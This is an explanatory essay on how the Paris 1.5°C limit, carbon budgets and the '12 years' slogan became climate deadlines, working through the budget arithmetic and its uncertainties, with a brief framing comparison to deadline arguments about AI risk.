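# Carbon budgets, the 1.5°C limit and tipping points as climate deadlines, and what they teach about deadlines for AI risk

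## Where the 1.5°C limit came from and what it measures

A climate deadline is a claim that the world must act on climate change by a certain date, or before warming reaches a certain level, because afterwards it will be too late. The best-known deadlines are based on the 1.5°C limit, the lower of two temperature goals in the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015. People who cite these deadlines often treat a threshold in nature, a limit that governments negotiated, and a calendar date as the same thing.

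The 1.5°C limit is a human choice, unlike a threshold in nature, which exists whether or not anyone has found it. An ice sheet, for example, might have a level of warming past which it goes on losing ice even if the warming stops. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) describes the Paris temperature goals as policy benchmarks, meaning limits that governments negotiated in order to contain harm. It argues that climate science cannot identify a specific increment of warming as the boundary between today's already dangerous climate and a catastrophic one. Converting 1.5°C into a year such as 2030 requires estimating how much more carbon dioxide (CO2) would bring warming to that level, and then assuming how fast the world will go on emitting it.

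Deadline framing presents a problem as a race that people win or lose by a fixed date, quantity or level. In climate politics, it usually treats a negotiated limit as a natural threshold and then attaches a date. A very clear example is the joint editorial that 56 newspapers published on the eve of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. As Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) recounts, the editorial took 2°C as the limit, gave global emissions five to ten years to peak, and said of climate change that "our prospects of taming it will be determined in the next 14 days". Arguments about the risks of advanced AI often take the same form, and climate deadlines have a longer record to examine.

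Tipping points are thresholds beyond which a natural system reorganises itself. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which many participants in the international climate talks, like newspapers, confused them with the temperature targets agreed in those talks.

### From "dangerous interference" to 2°C

The talks take place under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Its aim, set out in Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the air at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate, anthropogenic meaning human-caused. Governments are to reach that level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to stay out of danger and for economic development to continue sustainably. The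 article defines the level by the concentration of gases in the air, not by temperature, and gives no number for it.

Science alone could not define "dangerous" climate change. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), Chris Field of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, told delegates in 2013 that a definition has to settle which impacts to avoid, in what sort of future world, with what probability, and for whom. His point was that these answers need value judgments as well as data. A richer world with better sea walls can withstand more warming than a poor one, and a village that is already losing its land may reasonably call the present climate dangerous.

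The idea of 2°C as a possible limit predates the convention. In the 1970s William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, observed that distinct climatic regimes differ by around 5°C and that the present climate is near the warm end of the range. Nordhaus wrote that another 2°C or 3°C of warming would take the world outside anything in the record of the last several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief calls this a tangential point in the papers where it appeared. Nordhaus was arguing that such temperatures would be unfamiliar, and had not found that damage increases sharply at 2°C.

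In 1990 researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute considered sea level, CO2 concentration and temperature as possible measures, and suggested 2°C as a limit for avoiding the worst impacts. They also warned that warming beyond 1°C might set off rapid, unpredictable responses and extensive harm to ecosystems, so they did not present 2°C as safe. Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, traces the number to rules of thumb that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s to guide their thinking and policy.

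Politicians adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, when the environment ministers of the European Union declared that global average temperature should not rise more than 2°C above its pre-industrial level. According to Climatica's *1.5 and 2°C*, they also said that efforts to cut emissions should aim to keep CO2 below 550 parts per million. European heads of government confirmed the goal in 2005 and 2007. The United States resisted, and its diplomats reportedly removed mentions of 2°C from a draft summit statement at the G8, a group of large economies, in 2008. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 recognised the goal but made no binding commitments to meet it. A year later, in Cancun, governments formally wrote it into the UN process.

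Over those decades the number stayed the same, but the reasons for it shifted from the range of past climates to expected damage and then to what governments could agree on. Richard Betts, a scientist at Britain's Met Office, has compared it to a speed limit. The danger of driving at a given speed depends on the road, the weather and the driver, but a separate limit for every situation would be unworkable, so authorities use judgment and experience to set one simple figure. Nothing happens to a car at exactly the posted speed, and a rounded temperature limit can likewise be useful to policy without marking a point where the physics changes.

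### The campaign for 1.5°C

Small island states and the least developed countries rejected the 2°C limit before it was official. At Copenhagen, they said a limit of 1.5°C would be essential for their survival, according to Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015). Governments did not adopt 1.5°C, but they promised to review the 2°C goal with these countries' concerns in mind. The Cancun agreements made this a formal review, set for 2013 to 2015. By then more than 100 countries favoured the lower figure. In *A history of the 1.5°C target*, Cointe and Guillemot (2023) trace the target to a political push within the negotiations, which climate science took up afterwards.

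The review centred on meetings between June 2013 and February 2015 in which government delegates put some 260 questions to more than 70 experts, many of them from the IPCC. Until then many people had treated 2°C as a guardrail, a line up to which the world would be safe. The two officials who chaired the meetings concluded that this idea no longer worked, since significant impacts were already occurring at the 0.85°C of warming that the IPCC then reported. They proposed calling 2°C a "defence line" instead, an upper limit to hold firmly, with less warming always preferable.

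The experts had much less evidence about 1.5°C itself. Few studies had looked at that level of warming, so IPCC scientists used the risks projected for the near term, when the world would be around 1.5°C warmer, as a stand-in. They expected a lower limit to spare some coral reefs and some Arctic sea ice, and to leave farmers more room to adapt. The drawbacks they listed were more expensive mitigation and a heavier reliance on removing CO2 from the air, which would affect land use. The chairs' summary describes the science on 1.5°C as "less robust" than the science on 2°C. The experts could not tell whether risk only rises gradually between the two levels or also jumps at some point. As a precaution, they advised keeping warming as far below 2°C as possible.

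That is a good argument for less warming, but it does not single out 1.5°C. The same reasoning would have supported 1.4°C or 1.6°C.

The wording of the temperature goal remained open almost to the end of the negotiations. A comparison of drafts from OKFN Labs shows that the Paris text of 9 December 2015 still had rival options, including "below 2°C" and "well below 2°C". The final version followed three days later. Its Article 2, as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Paris Agreement* (2016), sets the aim of keeping the rise in global average temperature since pre-industrial times "well below 2°C" and of "pursuing efforts" to stop it at 1.5°C, so governments are to achieve the first goal and try for the second. The reason given is that this would "significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change", a claim that less warming means less risk. Article 2 attaches no year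 to either temperature and does not describe 1.5°C as a point of no return.

The 1.5°C limit therefore had several grounds. Vulnerable countries argued from their own survival. Experts supplied ecological evidence that less warming would do less harm, though the evidence for 1.5°C in particular was still thin. Kopp and colleagues give most weight to evidence of economic harm and to the protection of people in vulnerable places, and allow that worries about abrupt change in nature arguably played a part too. Bargaining then decided which figures entered the treaty and how firmly. The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C appeared only in 2018, three years after governments had adopted the goal. Nobody derived the limit from a known threshold for abrupt harm, so a deadline based on it includes a political judgment about how much harm to accept, although this doesn't make the limit a bad one.

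### Measuring warming

The 1.5°C limit is measured against "pre-industrial levels", which the Paris Agreement does not define, as Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, points out. The IPCC uses the average temperature for 1850 to 1900 as a practical stand-in for the time before heavy industry, because that is the earliest period with reliable measurements from nearly the whole globe. A different baseline would raise or lower every later warming figure.

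The next choice is whether to measure warming over a single year or a longer period. An El Niño, for example, temporarily warms the tropical Pacific and raises the global average, whatever happens to emissions. During the 2013–2015 review, delegates asked whether projections were still reliable, because warming had seemed to slow over the previous 15 years. The experts told them to look at trends over several decades. When delegates raised the idea of setting partial temperature limits for each decade, the IPCC scientists advised against it because a few cool or warm years could lead people to wrong conclusions that would be hard to correct.

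A longer average smooths out year-to-year variation but lags behind current warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts average observed warming for 2016 to 2025 at 1.26°C. That figure corresponds to the middle of the decade, around the end of 2020, and the world was warmer by 2025. Anyone who waited for a ten-year average to reach 1.5°C would learn of the crossing about five years late.

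For this reason climate scientists also estimate human-induced warming, the part of observed warming that human activity has caused. Because this measure excludes natural swings, it can give a figure for the current year that isn't skewed by that year's weather. Forster and colleagues find that human activity caused 1.24°C of the decade's average warming of 1.26°C, so the two measures are nearly equal over ten years, though they can differ more in a single year.

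Observed warming reached 1.52°C in 2024, above the Paris figure, according to IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing that summarises the same research for policymakers. A strong El Niño had raised the temperature, and Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* adds unusually warm water in the North Atlantic as a second cause. In 2025 observed warming fell to 1.39°C, while human-induced warming rose slightly to 1.37°C. Natural variation therefore accounted for roughly 0.15°C of the 2024 figure.

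The global temperature rose above the 1.5°C limit in 2024 and fell back below it in 2025, even though the human influence on the climate grew in between. The drop of 0.13°C was about as large as five years of human-induced warming at the current pace, which Forster and colleagues estimate at 0.27°C per decade. A one-year reading can therefore be off by about five years of warming in either direction. The hot year still matters because people and ecosystems live through the actual temperature, but it is weak evidence on whether long-term warming has reached 1.5°C.

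Human-induced warming was 0.13°C below the limit in 2025 and rising at 0.27°C per decade, a rate that would bring it to the limit in just under five years. IGCC therefore expects it to pass 1.5°C around 2030, and expects at least one more individual year above that level before then. Scientists will not be able to measure exactly when human-induced warming passes the limit. The margin of error on observed warming in 2025 was ±0.13°C, which was larger than the gap between that year's temperature and the limit. For average human-induced warming over 2016 to 2025, the estimated range was 1.0°C to 1.5°C, so its upper end had already reached the limit.

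The global average also combines land and ocean, which have warmed by different amounts. Over the last decade, land was 1.81°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and the ocean surface 1.03°C warmer, according to IGCC. In a world at 1.5°C, most inhabited places would have warmed by more than that.

### Net zero and overshoot

Net zero means removing as much CO2 from the atmosphere as is emitted, so that the total emitted stops growing. Because warming rises roughly in line with that total, the experts in the UNFCCC review explained that halting it at any level, such as 1.5°C or 3°C, requires reaching net zero at some point. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement contains a broader version, a balance between emissions and removals of all greenhouse gases in the second half of this century.

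Overshoot means passing a temperature limit for a time and later returning below it. Returning would require removing large amounts of CO2 from the air. The 1.5°C scenarios available to the experts in 2015 already relied on overshoot, so when governments adopted the limit, the known ways to meet it involved first exceeding it. Many impacts of the warmer period, including ocean acidification, would last for centuries or millennia even after a return to 1.5°C.

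## How a temperature limit becomes a carbon budget

Governments that want to keep warming below 1.5°C need to know the remaining carbon budget, which is the amount of CO2 that humanity can still emit with a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated level. In June 2026, Forster and colleagues estimated this budget at 130 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, counting from the start of that year. The world emits about 42 Gt of CO2 a year.

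Nobody can measure a carbon budget directly, so scientists calculate it from five other estimates. A change of two hundredths of a degree in one of them can add or remove a year's worth of emissions.

### From yearly emissions to a running total

Early climate policy set goals for the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, as the UNFCCC did, or for emissions in particular years. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required most rich countries to limit their average yearly emissions over a five-year period. These goals did not specify how much CO2 the world could emit in total.

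In 2009 several papers showed that temperature depends far more on total CO2 emissions than on their timing. Myles Allen and colleagues estimated that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,670 Gt of CO2, would most likely lead to peak warming of 2°C, and that humanity had already emitted about half of that amount. Malte Meinshausen and colleagues calculated that emitting 1,000 Gt of CO2 in the first half of this century would give the world a 25% chance of passing 2°C, and that emitting 1,440 Gt would raise the chance to 50%. Damon Matthews and colleagues found that the ratio of warming to total emissions stays nearly constant over time and hardly depends on the rate of emissions. Their range for this ratio works out at 0.27°C to 0.57°C per 1,000 Gt of CO2.

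The ratio stays steady because two effects nearly cancel. Each tonne of CO2 added to the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But as total emissions grow, the ocean and land absorb a smaller share of them, so more of each new tonne stays in the air. The IPCC accepted the near-linear relationship in 2013 and reaffirmed it in 2021. Allen and Matthews now coauthor the yearly updates that Forster and colleagues publish.

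Suppose the world emitted 40 Gt of CO2 a year for ten years, or 20 Gt a year for twenty years, and then stopped. Either way it would emit 400 Gt and, at the current central estimate of the ratio of warming to cumulative emissions, end up about 0.18°C warmer. Halving annual emissions would slow the warming, but it would continue until emissions stopped. The policy question therefore changed from how much the world may emit each year to how much it may emit in total.

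If the goal were instead to hold CO2 at a fixed concentration, the world could go on emitting some of it for a long time, as long as the ocean and land absorbed the gas at the same rate. Temperatures would keep rising slowly as the deep ocean warmed.

### The five inputs

Forster and colleagues apply the method of the IPCC's 2021 assessment to newer data each year. The method starts from the warming that people have already caused. The 2026 edition uses the average for 2016 to 2025, which is 1.24°C, so a single El Niño year has little effect on the budget.

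The next quantity is the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), the warming caused per 1,000 Gt of CO2. TCRE is the modern name for the ratio that Matthews and colleagues estimated. The central estimate is 0.45°C, and the IPCC's likely range in 2021 was 0.27°C to 0.63°C, so a tonne of CO2 may cause more than twice as much warming at the top of the range as at the bottom.

The third input is the warming still to come after CO2 emissions stop, which scientists call the zero emissions commitment. The ocean keeps absorbing CO2, which cools the planet. But the ocean also keeps warming, and as it takes in less heat, the surface warms. The best estimate is that these two effects balance, so the central calculation sets this input to zero. It still adds uncertainty, because a delayed warming of only 0.06°C would eliminate the whole 130 Gt.

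The budget counts only CO2, as Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* points out, so dividing it by total greenhouse gas emissions (56.8 Gt of CO2 equivalent in 2024) gives the wrong number of years. But methane, nitrous oxide and sulphur dioxide also change the temperature, so the scientists set aside part of the remaining warming for them, 0.10°C in the 2026 edition.

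That 0.10°C is the net result of opposing changes. Cutting methane cools the planet, while cutting sulphur dioxide warms it, because sulphur forms aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases. By Forster and colleagues' central estimate, greenhouse gases alone had already caused more than 1.5°C of warming on average over 2016 to 2025, but the net cooling from other human influences kept the total to 1.24°C.

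The allowance also depends on cuts that mostly have yet to happen. In the scenarios behind it, methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide by about four fifths. Sulphur emissions have fallen 15% since 2019, according to IGCC, but the concentration of methane in the air rose by 3.7% between 2019 and 2025. If sulphur emissions keep falling and methane emissions don't, the resulting warming won't be offset by the cooling from lower methane.

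The last input covers feedbacks that the other four miss. Thawing permafrost, for example, releases carbon that warms the planet further and thaws more permafrost. The central estimate of how much these feedbacks change the 1.5°C budget is only 7 Gt.

### The June 2026 calculation

The method amounts to two steps. The first takes the warming still available for CO2 and divides it by the TCRE:

(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 Gt

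Because the 1.24°C is a ten-year average, the 360 Gt runs from the middle of the decade, around the end of 2020. The second step subtracts the 213 Gt that the world emitted between then and the end of 2025, along with the 7 Gt for feedbacks:

360 − 220 ≈ 140 Gt

The published budget is 130 Gt. Rounding probably explains the difference, since the paper gives its inputs to two decimal places and its budgets to the nearest 10 Gt. Replacing 1.24°C with 1.243°C would lower the answer to 130 Gt.

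Emissions from 2021 to 2025 used up almost 60% of the 360 Gt allowance available at the end of 2020.

### How far the result can move

At a TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, each 0.01°C in the estimate of past warming changes the budget by about 22 Gt, or half a year of emissions. No one knows past warming nearly that precisely. The 1.24°C figure is based on three methods of separating human influence from natural swings, which individually give 1.21°C, 1.22°C and 1.29°C. The budget would be about 200 Gt using the lowest of these estimates and about 25 Gt using the highest.

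The pollutants other than CO2 matter even more. Forster and colleagues estimate that the budget could be around 200 Gt higher or lower depending on how successfully the world cuts them. The 1.5°C budget could therefore be as large as about 330 Gt, or already gone. How much CO2 we can still emit depends partly on what farmers, gas companies and shipping lines do about other gases.

The remaining budget is so sensitive because it is a small remainder of a very large total. The IPCC estimates that people emitted roughly 2,400 Gt of CO2 between 1850 and 2019, and they have emitted another 250 Gt or so since then. The 130 Gt is about 5% of that, so an error that would hardly matter in an estimate of the total can be as large as the remaining budget.

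Scientists also give different budgets for different odds of staying within the temperature limit. The table lists Forster and colleagues' budgets from the start of 2026, in Gt of CO2.

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 1,210 | 2,300 |
| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
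| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |
| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 |

News reports usually quote the 50% row, which gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The budget for a two-in-three chance is 80 Gt, and for a nine-in-ten chance it is 10 Gt, about three months of emissions. Which row to use depends on how much risk people will accept, so it is a second value judgment, in addition to the choice of the 1.5°C limit.

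Small changes in the limit affect the budget as much as changes in the odds do. At even odds, raising the limit from 1.5°C to 1.6°C more than doubles the budget, to 320 Gt. Each further tenth of a degree up to 2°C adds 180 or 190 Gt.

The odds in the table reflect only uncertainty about the TCRE. When Forster and colleagues also include uncertainty about delayed warming, other pollutants and feedbacks, the budgets for low temperature limits at high odds fall below zero. A negative budget means that the world has already emitted too much CO2 to stay below the limit at those odds, even if emissions stopped at once. Some model studies suggest that removing a large amount of CO2 afterwards would undo less warming than emitting it had caused.

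### Why the budget keeps changing

The 2025 edition of the same update gave a budget of 130 Gt from the start of 2025, as Carbon Brief reported. The world then emitted about 42 Gt, but the 2026 edition gave 130 Gt again. The Indian magazine Down To Earth listed the 2025 budgets for slightly higher limits as 310 Gt for 1.6°C and 490 Gt for 1.7°C, and both were 10 Gt larger a year later.

Matthew Jones, who reviewed the 2026 paper for the journal, asked why warming and the budgets had changed less than expected. Forster and colleagues replied that a new version of a major temperature dataset had slightly lowered the estimate of past warming. They added that new observations generally shift the result, so it does not always follow the previous year's trend. Climate Change Tracker likewise explains that human-induced warming rose by less than expected, which largely offset another year of emissions.

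Each edition recalculates the whole budget using a ten-year window that has moved forward by one year, rather than subtracting last year's emissions from last year's budget. The amount subtracted for emissions since the middle of the window rose only from 204 Gt to 213 Gt. Most of the effect of the extra year should have appeared as higher warming, but both editions used 1.24°C. The 2025 edition had estimated human-induced warming at 1.22°C but used the higher figure in its budget, so its calculation included a little natural warming. The allowance for other pollutants also fell from 0.11°C to 0.10°C, which added 22 Gt to the budget.

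The standstill also followed an unusually large drop. The 2024 edition had put the budget at 200 Gt from the start of that year, so it fell by 70 Gt in one year and did not change in the next. The world emitted about 84 Gt over those two years, so the total fall was close to what simple subtraction would predict. A single year's change in the budget, like a single year's temperature, is weak evidence of the trend.

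Comparing budgets published years apart requires accounting for their different starting dates. In a 2018 special report, the IPCC gave 580 Gt for even odds of staying below 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2018. In 2021 it gave 500 Gt, counted from the start of 2020. The two budgets agree well, because the world emitted a little over 80 Gt in the two years between those dates. The IPCC also noted in 2018 that its budget would be 770 Gt if global temperature were measured by combining air temperatures over land with water temperatures at the sea surface.

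The remaining carbon budget fell by 370 Gt, from 500 Gt in the 2021 assessment to 130 Gt in the 2026 update. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 Gt of the fall to emissions from 2020 to 2025. Better models of pollutants other than CO2 account for about 100 Gt. Aerosols have a larger cooling effect in these models than in earlier ones, so more hidden warming will emerge as the air gets cleaner, which leaves less room for CO2. A newer set of emissions scenarios reduced the budget by about 10 Gt, and higher recent warming reduced it by a few tens of Gt more.

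About two thirds of the fall is therefore CO2 that people emitted. The other third, roughly 120 Gt, comes from revised estimates and is almost as large as the remaining budget.

Estimates made at about the same time also differ. The Global Carbon Project, a network of researchers who track emissions, put the remaining 1.5°C budget at 170 Gt in late 2025, according to Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget*. The figure in the June 2026 update is 40 Gt lower, even though Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the Global Carbon Project's report, also coauthored the update. The difference is about a year of emissions, but it corresponds to less than 0.02°C of warming.

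The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), an international body that coordinates climate research, is preparing a new assessment of the TCRE and of the warming after emissions stop. WCRP's *TCRE and ZEC Assessment Workshop* describes these two quantities as the main determinants of the remaining budget. Forster and colleagues plan to use the assessment in their next edition, so the 2027 budget may be revised again for reasons unrelated to emissions in 2026.

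### False precision and room for delay

Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Oslo, argued in a 2018 commentary that scientists should stop presenting a single carbon budget. According to one study at the time, the world could continue current emissions for another 20 years and still limit warming to 1.5°C, while according to another, it had already used up the budget. Peters considered both results defensible because they rested on different but reasonable choices about how to measure temperature, what odds to accept and how to treat other pollutants.

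This objection has become more serious as warming has approached the limit. In 2018, an uncertainty of 200 Gt was about a third of the IPCC's 1.5°C budget. Now it is larger than the budget. It is still only about a fifth of the 2°C budget, which remains useful for planning in a way the 1.5°C budget no longer is. Forster and colleagues partly answer the objection by publishing budgets for seven different odds. But Peters, now one of their coauthors, could fairly reply that most people only hear the figure for even odds.

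Oliver Geden, a German political scientist, objects that a budget above zero suggests to governments that they can still emit. When the budget runs out, they can enlarge it on paper by assuming that someone will remove CO2 from the air later. Geden has argued that net zero emissions would be a better main target than a temperature, because a government can tell whether its own policies are moving towards net zero.

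Past revisions give some support to this worry. The IPCC's 2018 report raised the 1.5°C budget by about 300 Gt compared with its previous assessment because of better methods, so governments that had done little in the meantime had more room to emit. A politician who saw 130 Gt in 2025 and 130 Gt in 2026 might also conclude that a year of emissions had not reduced the budget. But revisions since 2021 have removed about 120 Gt, which any government that planned around the 2021 figure has lost. A government that waits for the next revision could therefore find the budget larger or smaller. The size of the revisions can't show whether budgets have in fact made governments slower to act, because that depends on political behaviour.

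The relationship that the 2009 papers found holds despite both objections. CO2 emissions have to reach net zero to stop the warming they cause, whether the 1.5°C budget is 30 Gt or 340 Gt. Geden and the defenders of carbon budgets both want emissions to reach net zero.

Net zero also needs an agreed way of counting. Over the past decade, governments' inventories show land absorbing 3.8 Gt of CO2 a year, while the accounts that Forster and colleagues use show land-use change releasing about 5 Gt a year. The gap exists mainly because governments count the extra CO2 that forests on managed land absorb when they grow faster in CO2-rich air. The budget calculation treats that extra growth as part of nature's response to emissions, which the TCRE already includes. If every country reached net zero by its own accounts and the gap stayed the same, the cumulative emissions that drive warming would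 still grow by almost 9 Gt a year.

The TCRE also varies less than the budget. Its likely range spans a little more than a factor of two, while the 1.5°C budgets in the table run from 10 Gt to 480 Gt. At the central estimate, a year of current emissions adds about 0.02°C of warming. That was true when the budget was 500 Gt and will still be true in the first year after it reaches zero.

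## How a carbon budget becomes a date

Dividing a carbon budget by a rate of emissions turns it into a date. At the start of 2026, the remaining budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C was 130 Gt. At 42 Gt a year, it would last 3.1 years and run out early in 2029.

This calculation assumes that emissions stay at 42 Gt a year until the budget is gone and then stop overnight, which nobody expects. Forster and colleagues also publish a version in which emissions fall to zero in a straight line. Over any given period, a straight-line fall to zero releases half as much CO2 as constant emissions would, so the same budget lasts twice as long:

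2 × 130 ÷ 42 ≈ 6.2 years

Emissions would have to fall by 6.8 Gt every year, which is 16% of the current total, and would reach zero early in 2032. Each year that emissions stay at 42 Gt shortens the time left for the cuts by two years.

| Cuts begin at the start of | Budget left | Time to reach zero | Cut needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 130 Gt | 6.2 years | 6.8 Gt |
| 2027 | 88 Gt | 4.2 years | 10 Gt |
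| 2028 | 46 Gt | 2.2 years | 19 Gt |
| 2029 | 4 Gt | 10 weeks | the whole 42 Gt |

The date also depends on the chosen odds of staying below the limit. At current emissions, the budget for a nine-in-ten chance of staying below 1.5°C lasted until the end of March 2026, while the budget for a one-in-ten chance would last until the middle of 2037. The even-odds date could move almost five years earlier or later, depending on whether methane and other pollutants are successfully cut. For 2°C, the even-odds budget would last 25 years at current emissions, or 50 years if emissions fell in a straight line to zero.

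### Why the warming trend gives a different date

On the current trend, warming would cross 1.5°C around 2030, about a year after the budget runs out. Forster and colleagues do not expect the two dates to match exactly, because they mark different events.

The budget date is when the world would emit the last tonne of CO2 compatible with the 1.5°C limit. At the central estimate of warming per tonne of CO2 (the TCRE), another 130 Gt would add about 0.06°C, raising human-induced warming from 1.37°C in 2025 to 1.43°C. Most of the remaining 0.07°C is the allowance for pollutants other than CO2. That allowance covers the whole transition to net zero, so much of this warming would come after the budget was used up. Any delayed warming from past CO2 emissions would put more time between the budget date and the date when warming reaches 1.5°C.

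The trend date is when warming from all pollutants together would reach 1.5°C if the recent pace continued. That pace is uncertain. The last 0.13°C would take six and a half years at 0.2°C per decade, the low end of Forster and colleagues' range, and a little over three years at 0.4°C per decade, the high end.

Neither calculation includes any estimate of damage.

### What the IPCC wrote in 2018

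The most famous climate date, 2030, became known through the slogan that the world had "12 years" to act. The date comes from the IPCC's October 2018 special report on 1.5°C. Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) estimated in the report's summary for policymakers, *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, that human activity had caused about 1.0°C of warming and was adding 0.2°C per decade. If warming continued at that rate, it was "likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052".

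On the central estimates, warming would cross 1.5°C in the early 2040s, since half a degree at 0.2°C per decade takes 25 years. The year 2030 was the early end of the range, for a world that was already warmer than the central estimate or was warming faster. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to this range, which runs from 12 to 34 years after 2018. The method behind the range calculates the time left from observed warming alone, without a model-based carbon budget.

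The year 2030 is also a milestone in the model pathways that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In these pathways, CO2 emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. The middle half of the pathways cut emissions by between 40% and 60% by 2030. In most pathways that kept warming below 2°C, the cut by 2030 was about 25%, and emissions reached net zero around 2070. Emissions in these pathways start to fall immediately, so 2030 is not the last year in which to begin cutting them.

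The summary also included carbon budgets, which give more dates when divided by the world's emissions at the time, 42 Gt a year. The budget for even odds would have lasted until late 2031 by one measure of global temperature and until 2036 by another. The budget for a two-in-three chance would have lasted until the end of 2027 by the first measure. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to CO2 and other pollutants could change any of these budgets by 400 Gt, or nearly ten years of emissions.

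None of these results was a deadline for avoiding catastrophe. Allen and colleagues described climate risks as higher at 1.5°C of warming than they were in 2018, but lower than at 2°C.

Later evidence has moved the central estimate for reaching 1.5°C to the early end of the 2018 range. Using newer data and methods, Forster and colleagues put human-induced warming in 2017 about 0.1°C above the IPCC's estimate for that year, and warming has since sped up. The slogan's year was therefore a good guess at when warming would reach 1.5°C, although most people who repeated the slogan meant something else by it.

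### How "12 years" spread

On 8 October 2018 the *Guardian* published its story under the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In *Communications*, a chapter on the IPCC, Pearce and Lindemer describe the headline as an interpretation of two separate statements in the report. It used the early end of a 22-year range, left out the condition that warming continues at its current rate, and put "catastrophe" where the IPCC had written 1.5°C.

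A science news site similarly headlined its story *UN gives 12 year deadline to crush climate change*. Carbon Brief's press summary quoted another report that the world had "barely 10 years" to get climate change under control, and noted a similar focus at CNN. The UN secretary-general, Guterres (2018), gave no year in *Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report*, but warned that "we are running out of time".

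*Climate change needs ever increasing attention* (2018), by the press monitoring group Media Matters, found that American coverage of climate change peaked for the year on 8 October, yet most of the 50 largest US newspapers did not mention the report on their homepages that morning. Media Matters criticised editors for neglecting the report, and it too told readers that they had "only about a dozen years left".

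Campaigners spread the phrase much further than the first day's news had. Extinction Rebellion, a civil disobedience movement that began in Britain, adopted it, as did the Sunrise Movement, a group of young American activists. Pearce and Lindemer also found it in use at the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme. They suggest its spread was arguably among the greatest political effects of any IPCC report. Asayama and colleagues credit the 12-year headlines with sparking calls for radical action, including the school strikes, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency.

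The headlines probably amplified some of this activity without starting it. Greta Thunberg began the first school strike in Stockholm in August 2018, before the IPCC released its report. A hot summer, existing organisations and the report's own findings also contributed in the same months, so we can't isolate the slogan's effect.

Concordia University in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute in Germany both ran website clocks counting down to when the carbon budgets for 1.5°C and 2°C would be gone. Hayes (2021), in *The climate emergency*, recorded one countdown at 6 years, 333 days, 18 hours, 52 minutes and 25 seconds. Scientists round the carbon budget to the nearest 10 Gt, and the world takes 87 days to emit that much, so the hours, minutes and seconds have no scientific meaning. A running clock also suggests that time runs out at a fixed speed, but cutting emissions slows the countdown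 and reaching net zero would stop it.

In *Now or Never*, Boykoff and Pearman (2019) examined media coverage of the 2018 report and identified the 12-year deadline as a recurring trope. According to Pearce and Lindemer, Boykoff and Pearman argued that the deadline causes fear and disengagement among readers. Others have since tested this claim in experiments.

A much larger study covers nearly 250,000 American news articles that mentioned climate change between 2000 and 2021. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the sociologists Oscar Stuhler, Iddo Tavory and Robin Wagner-Pacifici used computational methods to find statements about the future and work out how many years ahead each one referred to. The average date given for the effects of climate change stayed close to 2060, so those effects came nearer as the years passed. But plans and targets were about 16 years away at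 both the start and the end of the period.

If the average plan is always 16 years away, its date gets one year later every year, from about 2016 for plans reported in 2000 to about 2037 for those reported in 2021. New long-range pledges could cause this shift even if governments postponed nothing. But the pattern suggests that a deadline as close as 2030 was unusual when the slogan appeared, and that the slogan did not shorten the usual planning horizon.

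Urgent language, such as demands to act now, became nearly twenty times as common over the same two decades. It came in short bursts around events such as the 2020 wildfires in California, then faded. The study found no matching change in the dates people attached to plans.

### The IPCC's silence and Allen's objection

The IPCC never issued an official clarification of the "12 years" claim. It tries to inform policy without recommending any, and under its communications strategy, spokespeople are meant to avoid statements that could look like advocacy. Correcting the slogan would have meant criticising people who wanted governments to act on its findings. Pearce and Lindemer point out that the IPCC had spent years building an authoritative scientific voice as a defence against climate sceptics, but now campaigners for faster action were being accused of misreading the IPCC.

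Individual scientists did object. Myles Allen had spent several days explaining to government delegates what the IPCC could and could not say about the approach of 1.5°C. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019), published that April, he supported the school strikes but thought the slogan was misleading under either of its two possible meanings.

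A 2030 deadline was wrong about the physics if it meant that climate chaos would begin that year. Allen wrote that the IPCC had drawn no boundary at 1.5°C "beyond which lie climate dragons", and Allen's best estimate was that warming would reach 1.5°C around 2040. Allen accepted that this could happen by 2030 if the world was already at 1.2°C and warming by 0.25°C per decade, but argued that another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike. Allen asked what they would think in 2030, when they would be taxpayers.

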